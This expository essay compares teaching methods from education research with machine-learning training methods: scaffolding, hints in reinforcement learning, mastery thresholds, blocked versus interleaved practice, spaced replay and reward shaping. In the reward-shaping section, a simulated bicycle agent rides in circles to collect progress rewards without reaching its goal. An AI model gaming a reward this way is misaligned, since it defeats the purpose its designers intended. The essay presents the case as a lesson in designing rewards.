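A 1978 experiment by David Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton became the main evidence for fitting help to the learner. Their tutors gave more help after a failure and less after a success. Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* reports effect sizes of 3.25 to 5.69, from only eight children in each of four groups. Even an effect of 3.25 would put the average child taught this way ahead of 99.9% of a comparison group, which is hard to believe of any teaching method.

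Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025), in *What it takes to tutor*, repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Tutors either demonstrated, gave verbal instructions, alternated between the two, or followed the 1978 rule. The children then worked alone, and those taught by the rule did no better than the others. The tutors followed their instructions about as often as in 1978 (68.9% of the time, compared with 70%), so careless tutoring doesn't explain the different results. The result counts against that rule for adjusting help, but it leaves open whether help is useful, because every group received some. Smit suggested to Hendrick that many three-year-olds could not keep their attention on the task.

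Computer-based help for older students has better support. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (2017) pooled 144 experimental studies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and found an average effect of 0.46, which puts the average student who had the help ahead of about 68% of those who didn't. The effect did not depend on whether the software changed the amount of help along the way, or on what rule it used to do so.

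Two smaller analyses had suggested otherwise. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found larger effects in studies without fading than in studies that faded help on a fixed schedule. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*, by Belland, Walker and colleagues, found that adjusting help to performance worked better than a fixed schedule. Fixed schedules may have done worse in both because they take help away from students who still need it, but the larger analysis didn't confirm the pattern. All three analyses compare studies that differed in much besides fading, so they are a weak test of its effect. Scaffolding does seem to help students, but it is still unknown whether fading is the reason.

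### The software around a model

AI engineers most often use "scaffolding" to mean agent scaffolding, the software that runs a language model in a loop, gives it tools such as a web browser or a code editor, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. With this software, a model can finish tasks that it couldn't complete in a single reply, much as the children could build the pyramid with a tutor beside them.

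The resemblance ends there, because engineers leave the software in place and running it does not change the model's weights. Similarly, nobody plans to take away an accountant's spreadsheet once the accountant has learned enough. Pea calls this kind of support "distributed intelligence", meaning ability that people and their tools have together, and reserves "scaffolding" for support that fades. Engineers borrowed only the name, so research on fading has no bearing on how to build agent scaffolding.

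Some methods that give the learner no help are also called scaffolding. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (Yu, Lee and Feng, 2026) cites "cognitive scaffolding theory", but its "Scaffolder" is a model that writes problems the learner can solve about half the time. This is a way of choosing problems of medium difficulty, like the methods in the previous section.

### Hints during reinforcement learning

Hints that a model receives in training and loses in the test are a real borrowing. They address a weakness of GRPO, which learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

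$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 8\%$$

so the model wastes about 92% of its groups of attempts. If a hint raises the pass rate to 40%, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - 0.6^8 - 0.4^8 \approx 98\%$$

Showing the full solution would raise the pass rate to 100%, and the signal would disappear again.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of hints at different strengths. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases $b$ in which "17" divides "97". A mild hint tells the model to rewrite the two numbers as $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. A stronger one points to the key step:

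$$9b + 7 - 9(b + 7) = -56$$

So $b + 7$ must divide 56. The base must be larger than 9 for the digit 9 to exist, which leaves 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

Training with such a hint goes as follows:

1. The software adds the hint to the problem, and the model makes eight attempts.
2. The automatic check looks only at the final answers, as it would without a hint.
3. The software changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely, given the problem and the hint.
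4. After training, the model faces new problems with no hints.

The difficulty is in the third step. If $x$ is the problem, $h$ the hint and $y$ a successful attempt, training raises $\pi(y \mid x, h)$, the probability of writing $y$ after seeing both, but the test depends on $\pi(y \mid x)$. The same weights produce both probabilities, so some of the improvement will usually carry over, but this isn't guaranteed. In the example, the stronger hint supplies the subtraction and leaves the model to list the divisors of 56, which it could perhaps do already. If the model's weakness was in finding the subtraction, it has practised the wrong part of the problem. If it copied the subtraction into its answer, training may make that step more likely even without the hint, but copying a step is easier than thinking of it.

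*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to deal with this by training a second model to write the hints. That model gets a higher reward for hints that produce a mix of successes and failures and whose benefit is likely to last after the hint is removed.

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) measured how far the benefit extends. It compared ordinary GRPO with two versions that always gave a hint, either pseudocode (an outline of a program in plain language) or the name of the key idea. All three trained until they solved about 60% of the training problems. The hinted versions took 70 and 60 steps, and the ordinary one took 170. All three did about equally well on close variations of those problems, but the hinted models did worse on more distant ones. The ordinary model's extra 100 or so steps of practice may explain part of the gap. The study did not test hints that faded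 during training.

### AutoScaffold

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test so far, uses another language model, GPT-5.5, as the teacher. Every 10 training steps, the teacher reads a selection of the student's recent attempts and writes advice for each type of task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the student often failed at placing two objects together because it picked the first one back up after putting it down. The teacher wrote a procedure for finding and placing the second object.

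The software tests new advice on reserved tasks against the current advice and against no advice, and the teacher then selects what to keep. At most half of the groups of attempts include the advice, so the student also practises without it. For mathematics, the teacher can also reveal the first part of a solution, and it sets how much to show for each problem.

All the test scores come from students working without help. In ALFWorld, the trained student succeeded at 93.9% of tasks, against 86.7% for the same kind of reinforcement learning without a teacher. (The two averages weight the six task types differently. With equal weights, the gap widens to about 9 points.) On questions that require a search engine, the score rose from 42.1% to 46.1%, and it rose just as much on five sets of questions unlike those in training. On mathematics, two models gained 1.4 and 2.0 points. The first model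 reached 70.1%, practically the same as the 70.0% for the method in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, which sets the strength of its hints by fixed rules.

These comparisons with no help favour AutoScaffold in one respect. Its teacher is a far stronger model than the students and may see the reference answers to the training tasks, so the students receive information that the baseline never gets. Comparisons between different ways of giving help are more useful for judging the borrowed idea. These are the ALFWorld results:

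| Help during training | Success without help (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.7 |
| AutoScaffold | 93.9 |
| AutoScaffold, with advice in every group | 86.0 |
| AutoScaffold, without trying out new advice first | 79.8 |
| A fixed set of advice from another method | 78.6 |

The fixed advice did worst, worse even than no help. But it was written for a different system, so the result may be due as much to unsuitable advice as to the lack of any adjustment.

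Giving advice in every group removed the whole benefit, and the GRPO signal doesn't explain why. By that measure, the student should always have advice if it brings the pass rate closer to 50%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula implies this and that it leaves out how learning carries over to unaided work. The experiment supports the educational theory's prediction that the student must also practise alone, which doesn't follow from the mathematics of the signal.

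Another experiment tested whether adjusting the advice mattered. At several points between steps 20 and 80, the researchers made three copies of the student and trained each for another 20 steps, one with revised advice, one with the old advice and one with none. The copy with revised advice did best every time. The comparison is fair because all three copies started from the same weights.

Whether AutoScaffold fades its help is less clear. In one ALFWorld run, the teacher gave advice more often during the first 50 steps, almost stopped by step 80, and then increased it again for the hardest type of task. In mathematics, the average share of each solution that it revealed rose from 28.7% to 33.7%, then fell to 26.7% by the end of training. The experiments support adjusting help and mixing it with unaided practice, but they don't isolate the effect of gradual withdrawal, because none of them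 kept the advice the same and varied only whether it declined.

### Removing the help completely

Yuntian Deng and colleagues tested withdrawing the help completely in 2024, using fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained models on problems with the reasoning steps written out between the question and the answer. They then deleted the steps a little at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training until the models had to answer immediately. A small GPT-2 model learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. Models trained without the steps could not get beyond four-digit numbers.

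Temporary help therefore worked far better than none, and the models kept the skill after the help was removed. The comparison with constant help is harder to interpret, because a model that always trains with written steps also writes them in the test, where they still help it, as paper helps a person doing long multiplication. Testing whether the removal had to be gradual would require a comparison with deleting all the steps at once and training for just as long.

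*Teach to Learn* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of fading in reinforcement learning. Its method reduces the influence of hinted attempts as the model's unaided attempts begin to provide a useful signal. This worked better than keeping that influence constant, and better than two schedules that reduced it at a preset rate. Fading too fast lost useful feedback early in training, and fading too slowly left the model adapting to problems with hints. The advantage over preset schedules matches what Belland and colleagues found for students, although the larger analysis of students did not support that finding.

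The amount of help matters as well as its timing. *ADHint* (2025) used the opening part of a solution as a hint and got the best results when the hint made up at most 20% of the solution. With that limit, average rewards stayed between 0.5 and 0.7. Longer hints made success too easy, and shorter ones gave too little guidance. The experiment compared different amounts of help, so it doesn't show whether the amount should shrink as the model improves.

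### A teacher for a small language model

*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied scaffolding to conversation. The student was a model with 125 million weights, trained on 100 million words. It replied to lines from telephone conversations, a larger teacher model wrote a better version of each reply, and the student was then trained to prefer the teacher's version. One training rule, CPO, was meant to keep the student close to the teacher's replies, while another, ORPO, allowed it more freedom.

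CPO did slightly better, averaging 30.90 on a set of language tests against 30.76 for ORPO. Salhan and colleagues interpret this in Vygotsky's terms, saying that CPO kept the student in a "tightly scaffolded region" of its zone of proximal development. But they also suggest that ORPO's freedom could encourage independence, so the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily and makes no prediction that these scores could test. They did not measure what the student could do with and without help, which is how Vygotsky defined the zone, and the teacher's help never faded. The length of the training sequences made a much larger difference than the choice of rule. With longer sequences, the CPO model averaged only 27.30.

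A second experiment did test a prediction. It used a different teacher model and controlled the difficulty of its language on a European scale for learners that runs from A1 to C2. If a good teacher stays just ahead of the learner, rising from A2 to C2 should work better than the reverse. The final averages on the language tests were 30.727 for rising difficulty and 30.728 for falling difficulty. Rising difficulty did better on a separate measure of how well the student's conversation held together, scoring 0.465 against 0.399. But its average on the language tests had fallen after every round, from 30.98 at the easiest level. The experiment also had no teacher that stayed at one level throughout for comparison, so it couldn't show whether changing the difficulty helped at all.

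## Mastery, blocked practice and spaced review

Teachers who make lessons progressively harder can use mastery learning to decide when to move on. Students must reach a set standard on one unit before they start the next. Evidence for Learning's *Mastery learning* dates the method to the 1960s and gives 80% on a unit test as the typical standard. Students who miss it get extra teaching, so the time spent on a unit varies, unlike in an ordinary course, where the time is fixed and the results vary.

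### Bloom's two standard deviations

The psychologist Benjamin Bloom made the most famous claim about such teaching in a 1984 essay, "The 2 Sigma Problem." He wrote that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (the "2 sigma" of the title), which would take an average student to the 98th percentile. He wrote that mastery learning in an ordinary class raised it by one, and he challenged educators to find an affordable method that came close to tutoring.

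In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel traced the evidence for this claim. Bloom's much-copied graph of the three methods was a hand-drawn illustration. The evidence came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who randomly assigned children in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to ordinary lessons, mastery learning or tutoring. After three weeks, the tutored children were two standard deviations ahead of those in ordinary lessons.

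But the tutored students received much more than a tutor. If they scored below 80% on a unit quiz in Anania's study, or below 90% in Burke's, they got corrections and then a second quiz. This gave them about an hour more teaching a week. Their tutors were specially trained to give feedback, examples and encouragement. Tutoring also replaced their lessons entirely, which earlier research had found more effective than adding tutoring to lessons.

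The children in the mastery group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and finished 1.1 standard deviations ahead. Von Hippel attributes about half of the famous effect to testing and feedback. That leaves 0.9 for the tutoring, including whatever the tutors' training added. Bloom had said that tutored students needed very little correction, but in Anania's experiment their scores rose between the first and second quizzes by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three.

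The tests were also narrow. The children studied probability or map-making, which Anania and Burke chose because the topics were unfamiliar, and the final test covered only those three weeks. In 1982, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 standard deviations when researchers used narrow tests of their own, but only 0.27 on standardized tests, and 0.33 overall. A 2020 analysis of randomized trials put the average effect at 0.37, and none of the 96 studies it reviewed reached two standard deviations. A third of a standard deviation is still very good for a school programme, but it moves an average student to about the 63rd percentile instead of the 98th.

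Reviews of mastery learning disagree for a similar reason. James Kulik, Chen-Lin Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns pooled 108 evaluations in 1990 and found an average gain of about half a standard deviation on examinations. Robert Slavin's 1987 review was much less favourable. It covered programmes in which a teacher gives a class a series of lessons and then a test with a pass mark of, say, 80%, as Slavin explains in *outcome based education is not mastery learning*. According to Great Hearts Institute's *Research on Mastery Learning*, Slavin found that students did better on tests written for the course, but he found no significant effect on standardized tests.

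Both reviews could be right. Corrections take time, so a class may learn the chosen units better but cover fewer of them. A test of those units would then show a gain that a broader test would not. Evidence for Learning currently estimates the benefit at five months of extra progress but calls the evidence limited. Mastery learning therefore probably helps people learn the material taught, but its wider benefits are uncertain. A gain of two standard deviations was never typical of human students, so it is a weak reason for an engineer to copy the method.

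### Training to a threshold

The rule is easy to copy:

1. Divide the training data into units.
2. Train on the first unit until the model gets, say, 90% of its test questions right.
3. Go on to the next unit and stop using the first.

A school can usually assume that students will remember most of unit one while they study unit two. A network may lose it through catastrophic forgetting, because both units use the same weights. A model with only two weights is enough to show how. Its output is

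$$\hat y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and each training step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(\hat y - y)\,x_i$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $\eta$ the learning rate. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) solve it, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. The model outputs 0.5, so training has to lower $w_1$. The second input is zero, so $w_2$ doesn't change. Training ends at (0, 0.5), which solves B but gives 0.5 on task A instead of 1.

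The model had the capacity to solve both tasks, because the weights (0, 1) solve A and B. Training on B alone can't find them, since nothing in B's data affects $w_2$. A stricter standard on task A wouldn't have helped, because the model's error on A was already zero and a test of A can't distinguish (0.5, 0.5) from (0, 1).

Going back to A does help. Suppose the model trains on each task in turn until it has solved it:

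| After training on | Weights | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A again | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 0.25 |
| B again | (0, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0 |
| A a third time | (0.125, 0.875) | 0 | 0.125 |

Each return halves the damage, and the weights approach (0, 1). Mixing the two tasks throughout training leads to the same weights. The threshold rule therefore lacks review of earlier units, and a higher pass mark can't replace that review.

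### When people learn better in blocks

If people forgot the way networks do, they too would learn best from mixed practice. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* by giving people and networks the same pair of tasks. In a game, about 200 adults decided whether to plant trees in one of two gardens. A tree's growth depended on how leafy it was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other, which the players had to discover over 400 training trials. One group did 200 trials in one garden and then 200 in the other (blocked practice). Other groups changed gardens every 20 trials, every two trials or at random (interleaved practice). Everyone then took the same test, with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order.

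The group with the longest blocks did better than the interleaved group, by an effect size of 0.47, even though the test closely resembled what the interleaved group had practised. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which models the same experiment, gives the test accuracies as 91.8% after blocked practice and 87.6% after interleaved practice. People more often kept a separate rule for each garden after blocked practice, while those who had interleaved practice were more likely to use a single compromise rule for both. The advantage in accuracy disappeared when each garden's rule combined leafiness and branches, a kind of rule that is hard to put into words. In a second experiment with the simple rules, blocked practice worked better for people who saw leafiness and branches as separate features before they began.

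The networks showed the opposite pattern. With interleaved training, an image-recognition network quickly reached almost perfect accuracy on both tasks. With blocked training, its accuracy fell to chance each time the task changed. Flesch and colleagues then trained another network to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees, which led it to represent leafiness and branches separately. Using those representations as a network's prior experience reduced the forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

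*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* also reports that people learned better from blocked training, here with 200 short stories whose events followed one of two patterns depending on where they took place. Simulated learners that didn't keep the two patterns separate suffered interference when trained in blocks.

How could a brain gain from an order that ruins a network? Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reproduced the human results by making two changes to a simple network. One change made its information about the current task "sluggish", so that some of the previous trial carried over:

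$$\tilde c_t = (1-\alpha)\,c_t + \alpha\,\tilde c_{t-1}$$

Here $c_t$ is the true signal for the current garden, $\tilde c_t$ is the signal that reaches the network, and $\alpha$ sets how much carries over from earlier trials. This carry-over explains why mixing gardens can confuse people. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the gardens alternate, the signal for the correct garden settles at two thirds of full strength, while in a long block it is close to full strength.

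The other change was a step of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Each garden's signal came to switch on one part of the network and switch off another. The network then kept much of what it had learned in the first garden when it trained in the second, as if the two-weight model had separate weights for A and B.

The model fits the human data well, but it is fragile as an engineering method. It needed a careful balance between the two kinds of learning, it forgot more as the blocks grew longer, and it handled only two tasks, each with an explicit signal. The unmodified network learned both tasks perfectly when it was trained on a mixture of them.

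### Two ways of learning in one network

Whether people learn better from blocked or interleaved practice can depend on the material. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from an earlier experiment in which people learned to sort items into categories. When a short rule defined the categories, blocked practice worked better, with an effect size of 0.47. When the categories depended on two features at once and no simple rule existed, interleaved practice worked better, with an effect size of 0.33.

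Their explanation is that a single network can learn in two ways. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary training, which does change them, is called in-weight learning. If the examples follow a simple rule, in-context learning solves the task, so the network makes few errors and training hardly changes its weights. If the examples don't follow a simple rule, the errors continue, training changes the weights, and blocked practice causes forgetting.

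Russin and colleagues trained a network on many small tasks so that it could learn in context, and it then showed both human patterns. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those tasks were rule-based and arranged in blocks, and the network's advantage with blocked examples could have come from that training. The researchers also tested two language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, that had no such preparation. In this task, an animal's colour determined one coordinate on a grid and its species the other, and the learner saw only nine of the 25 combinations. In the original study, 47 of 58 people worked out the rest after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved ones. Both language models also did better when the examples in the prompt came in blocks.

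Advice about blocked practice may therefore apply to the examples in a prompt, which all remain available to the model. It is much less likely to apply to training, where later examples can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

The same account predicts that a network will retain less when it learns from context, because it makes few errors and so changes its weights very little. When Russin and colleagues interfered with their network's ability to use the examples in its context, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but it retained more when they later tested it without those examples. They point to similar findings in people, who learn quickly when they can hold the answers in mind but remember less of them later.

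### Five classroom orders, compared

Yang, Bean and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering*, tested five orders from education against a random shuffle. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.1 to 13 billion weights, on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. Each model went through the questions once, since repeating the blocks would have turned blocked practice into a kind of interleaving. Three of the orders needed a difficulty score, which came either from the share of human candidates who got a question wrong or from the answers of six other language models. These are the average accuracies on three sets of medical questions, in per cent:

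| Order | Difficulty from people | Difficulty from models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.41 | 37.41 |
| Easy to hard | 37.46 | 37.83 |
| Blocked by topic | 37.47 | 37.47 |
| Blocked, easy to hard within each topic | 37.45 | 37.78 |
| Interleaved topics | 38.07 | 38.07 |
| Interleaved, with rising difficulty | 37.48 | 38.25 |

Simple interleaving beat the random order by 0.66 points on average. It was ahead for every model and every set of questions, though sometimes by only 0.2 points. When humans rated the difficulty, no other order gained as much as 0.1 points.

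Yang and colleagues report larger gains of up to 1.81 points, with an average of 1.02 across the sets of questions. These figures use whichever order did best in each case, so luck inflates them. The smallest model gained the most, but it started at 20.4%, about what guessing would give on questions with five options.

The study's count of 144 models also overstates its size. It multiplies six orders by four models, three sets of test questions and two sources of difficulty scores. But all the models trained on the same collection of questions, and half of the orders didn't use difficulty, so there were only 36 distinct combinations of model and order. The best order varied between models, and Yang and colleagues rightly warn against generalizing from a single model.

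Blocking did no harm here, perhaps because the topics didn't conflict. In the two-weight model, training on B would change nothing if B's right answer were 0.5, because the weights that solve A would already produce that answer. Questions about the heart and the lungs have the same format and draw on much of the same knowledge. One pass through a few hundred questions also leaves little time for training on one topic to make the model forget another.

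*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, tested skills that differ more from each other. It reports 761 fine-tuning runs on competition mathematics, using 12 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. When models were scored on both of the skills they had practised, interleaving beat blocking by an average of 4.8 percentage points and was ahead in 17 of 18 comparisons (six pairs of skills, with three runs each). Forgetting of the skill trained first accounted for 76% of the difference. An engineer who tests only the most recent skill, as the threshold rule encourages, would miss most of this difference.

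The effect of which skill was trained first was much less reliable. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points, but when Chen and colleagues repeated that comparison twice, they got 1.0 point in the same direction and then 1.5 points in the opposite direction. In two of the six pairs, the direction of the difference changed between runs. Doubling the amount of training data, by comparison, added 4.6 points.

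Chen and colleagues also created a deliberate conflict by splitting a set of problems at random and giving the two halves answers in different but equally correct styles. Blocking or mixing the halves made little difference to accuracy, but it changed how often the model used one of the styles, by 27 percentage points in one dataset and 44 in another. When both halves used the same style, the change was half a point. Labelling each problem with the style to use removed the effect. So the arrangement mattered when the halves required different styles and nothing in the problems indicated which to use.

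Mixing was also the safer choice in other recent tests. In *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025), models that learned to follow instructions from shuffled data averaged 36.49, compared with 35.32 for data in a fixed sequence. *Beyond Repetition* (2025) compared pretraining on simplified text and then ordinary text with pretraining on a mixture of the two. After fine-tuning, the two-stage order gained 0.1 to 0.4 points in a model with 124 million weights, but the benefit shrank or reversed at 256 million.

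### Spaced review

Mixing is easy if engineers have all the data at the start. But they often need to update a finished model, and then they have to decide how much old material to bring back and when. They call this reuse of old material "replay".

For people, spreading study over time is one of the best-supported ways to improve memory. Many flashcard programs also lengthen the gap after each successful review. They rely on the forgetting curve, which shows that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Hermann Ebbinghaus published it in 1885 after testing his own memory for nonsense syllables. The evidence for lengthening the gaps is weaker than the evidence for spacing itself. Jeffrey Karpicke and Henry Roediger found in 2007 that equal gaps led to better recall two days later than lengthening gaps did.

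Replay can work without any theory of human memory. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), small models learned English and then Spanish, reaching the same loss each time. They forgot less English when the learning rate was high for English and low for Spanish. A low rate slows the Spanish training, but mixing in replayed English data made it possible to use a high rate without the forgetting it otherwise causes.

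*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) borrows the flashcard method most literally. It uses SuperMemo-2, a scheduling rule for human learners, to decide when each training text should return. Each text gets a grade from 0 to 5 for how well the model predicts it. If reviews succeed, the first two gaps are one and six training steps, and each later gap is the previous one multiplied by an "ease factor" that starts at 2.5. A grade of 4 leaves the factor unchanged, so a text that always gets a 4 has gaps of 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps. A grade below 3 resets the gap to one step.

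A model with 1.1 billion weights correctly answered 54.3% of questions about old Wikipedia articles before an update on newer text. Afterwards it correctly answered 11.7% with no replay, 25.2% with randomly chosen replay, 27.4% with the hardest texts replayed first, and 49.0% with the flashcard schedule. But replaying the hardest texts first was much better for learning the new material, with 38.8% correct against about 20% for the schedule.

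There are several reasons for caution. If the questions had four options, as in the well-known test they imitate, guessing would score 25%. A score of 11.7% would then suggest that the model had partly lost the ability to answer in the required format, which is a different problem from forgetting facts. The benefit also depended heavily on the proportion of old material. Under the schedule, the model scored 49.6% on the old articles with 20% old material, but 23.6% with 5% and 23.4% with 35%. The reported margins of error cover the choice of questions, not variation between training runs. Atreya and colleagues didn't compare SuperMemo-2 with any other schedule of widening gaps, so even a reliable gain wouldn't show that a rule designed for human learners was responsible.

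Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, describe the forgetting curve as a "heuristic inspiration" and don't assume that language models forget as people do. Their method widens the gaps between reviews and favours examples the model is likely to have forgotten. Together, the two techniques beat replay at fixed intervals by 1.4 to 1.7 points on average in three models. Widening the gaps alone added 0.4, 0.2 and 1.5 points.

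Applying the curve to a network also requires a way to measure time. People forget as days pass, but a network forgets only when further training changes its weights. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures time by how far the weights have moved. One "day" is the total distance they travel in the first 24 steps of a new task. This worked somewhat better than counting training steps, scoring 42.5 overall compared with 41.3.

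Feng and colleagues then changed the schedule while keeping the amount of replay the same, which is the most direct test of the human numbers. The model learned 15 tasks in sequence:

| Days on which old material returned | Overall score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 (from human memory research) | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 (doubling) | 42.3 | −2.6 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 (squares) | 41.5 | −3.2 |
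| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (equal gaps) | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 (the human schedule reversed) | 37.2 | −7.8 |

The human schedule and simple doubling are nearly the same sequence and performed almost equally well, with slightly less forgetting under doubling. Widening the gaps seemed to help, but only by 1.6 points over equal gaps, for one small model and one order of tasks. A separate part of the method, a penalty for moving the weights too far from their earlier values, mattered more. Removing it made results 2.6 points worse.

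The benefit probably comes from how the weights change during training. Feng and colleagues found that the weights changed fastest at the beginning of each task, when the model was still making large errors, and more slowly later. Earlier skills are therefore most at risk of being forgotten just after a new task begins, so reviewing them often at that point would make sense even without evidence about human forgetting.

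## Reward and punishment from a human teacher

Curricula, hints and review schedules control what a learner works on. A teacher can also respond to what the learner does, for instance with praise, a biscuit or a scolding. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how such consequences change the behaviour of animals, and one of his techniques was shaping by successive approximations. If a pigeon never strikes a ball with its beak, a trainer can't reward it for doing so. The trainer instead gives it food first for looking at the ball, then only for approaching it, then only for touching it, and finally only for a proper strike.

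Reward and punishment work well on animals. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that trainers have used simple positive and negative signals to teach animals to guide blind people and find mines. The evidence for children is weaker. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to explain children's social behaviour as the result of reward and punishment. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, report that later researchers successfully reinforced altruism, but that the field largely moved on to other explanations, such as learning by observation and instruction.

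Training a machine with a human teacher's rewards and punishments assumes that the teacher's rewards form a pattern that a reward-maximizing learner can safely pursue. The method looks easy to transfer from people to machines because reinforcement learning already uses rewards.

### A bonus for progress

An agent that is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never get there by chance. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, drew on behavioural psychology to train an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their finding that the agent rode in circles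 with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

One of Skinner's trainers would have noticed the circling and changed the rule, but a fixed reward formula has to be safe from the start. Course slides from Brown University (2024) say that constantly adjusting rewards may be practical with a pet or a child, but question whether it is practical or desirable with robots.

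Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that is. Give every state $s$ a score, $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the theorem is that this bonus never changes which policy is best.

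Suppose an agent moves between three places. From A it can go only to B, and from B only to C. At C it can finish, for a reward of 10, or go back to A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it should obviously finish as soon as it reaches C. Now an engineer adds a bonus, either a fixed 2 for each forward move or a potential-based one with scores of 0 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 0 for the goal:

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Potential-based bonus |
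|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A to B | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Reward for B to C | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Reward for C back to A | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Reward for C to the goal | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Discounted total from C, finishing at once | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Discounted total from C, circling forever | 0 | 12.6 | −4 |

With the fixed bonus, a lap that starts at C is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 2 = 3.42$. Endless laps are worth $3.42 / (1 - 0.9^3) \approx 12.6$, so the best policy is to circle forever, like the bicycle. The potential-based bonus subtracts reward when the agent goes back. It also takes 4 off the reward for reaching the goal, but every route from C loses the same 4, so finishing still beats circling by 10 points.

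The reason is that the bonuses cancel along any route. Each state's potential enters the total once when the agent arrives and leaves it again when the agent moves on, so only the starting state's potential remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change where it started, so its route doesn't affect this sum. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other kind of bonus can make the wrong policy best unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

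The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but whether learning gets faster depends on the scores. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from it. In the example, those scores are 8.1, 9 and 10. Every correct move then earns a total of zero and going back to A earns −2.71, so the agent needs to look only one move ahead. An engineer who knew these scores would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal, can be used instead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, though they were much less sensitive to scaling.

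Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, a learner that gets the bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets none but starts with the potentials as its estimates of future reward. The safe form of reward shaping thus amounts to a better first guess. It keeps little of Skinner's idea, since it has no rising standard and needs no teacher to watch the learner.

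### What people mean by a reward

A person who gives rewards by hand can't calculate potentials. To teach a reward-maximizing learner safely, the person would have to penalize each backward step by roughly as much as they had rewarded the forward step. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people do anything like this. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to learners that responded to the feedback.

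They compared two hypotheses. The first is that people use rewards as reinforcement, expecting the learner to act to get more of them. The second is that people use rewards to communicate, expecting the learner to infer that an action was right. A child who gets a sweet for using the toilet could conclude either that toilets produce sweets or that using the toilet is correct. The difference shows when the rewards stop, because a learner that was only collecting rewards would have no reason to continue. *Social is special* gives the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences and who keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading.

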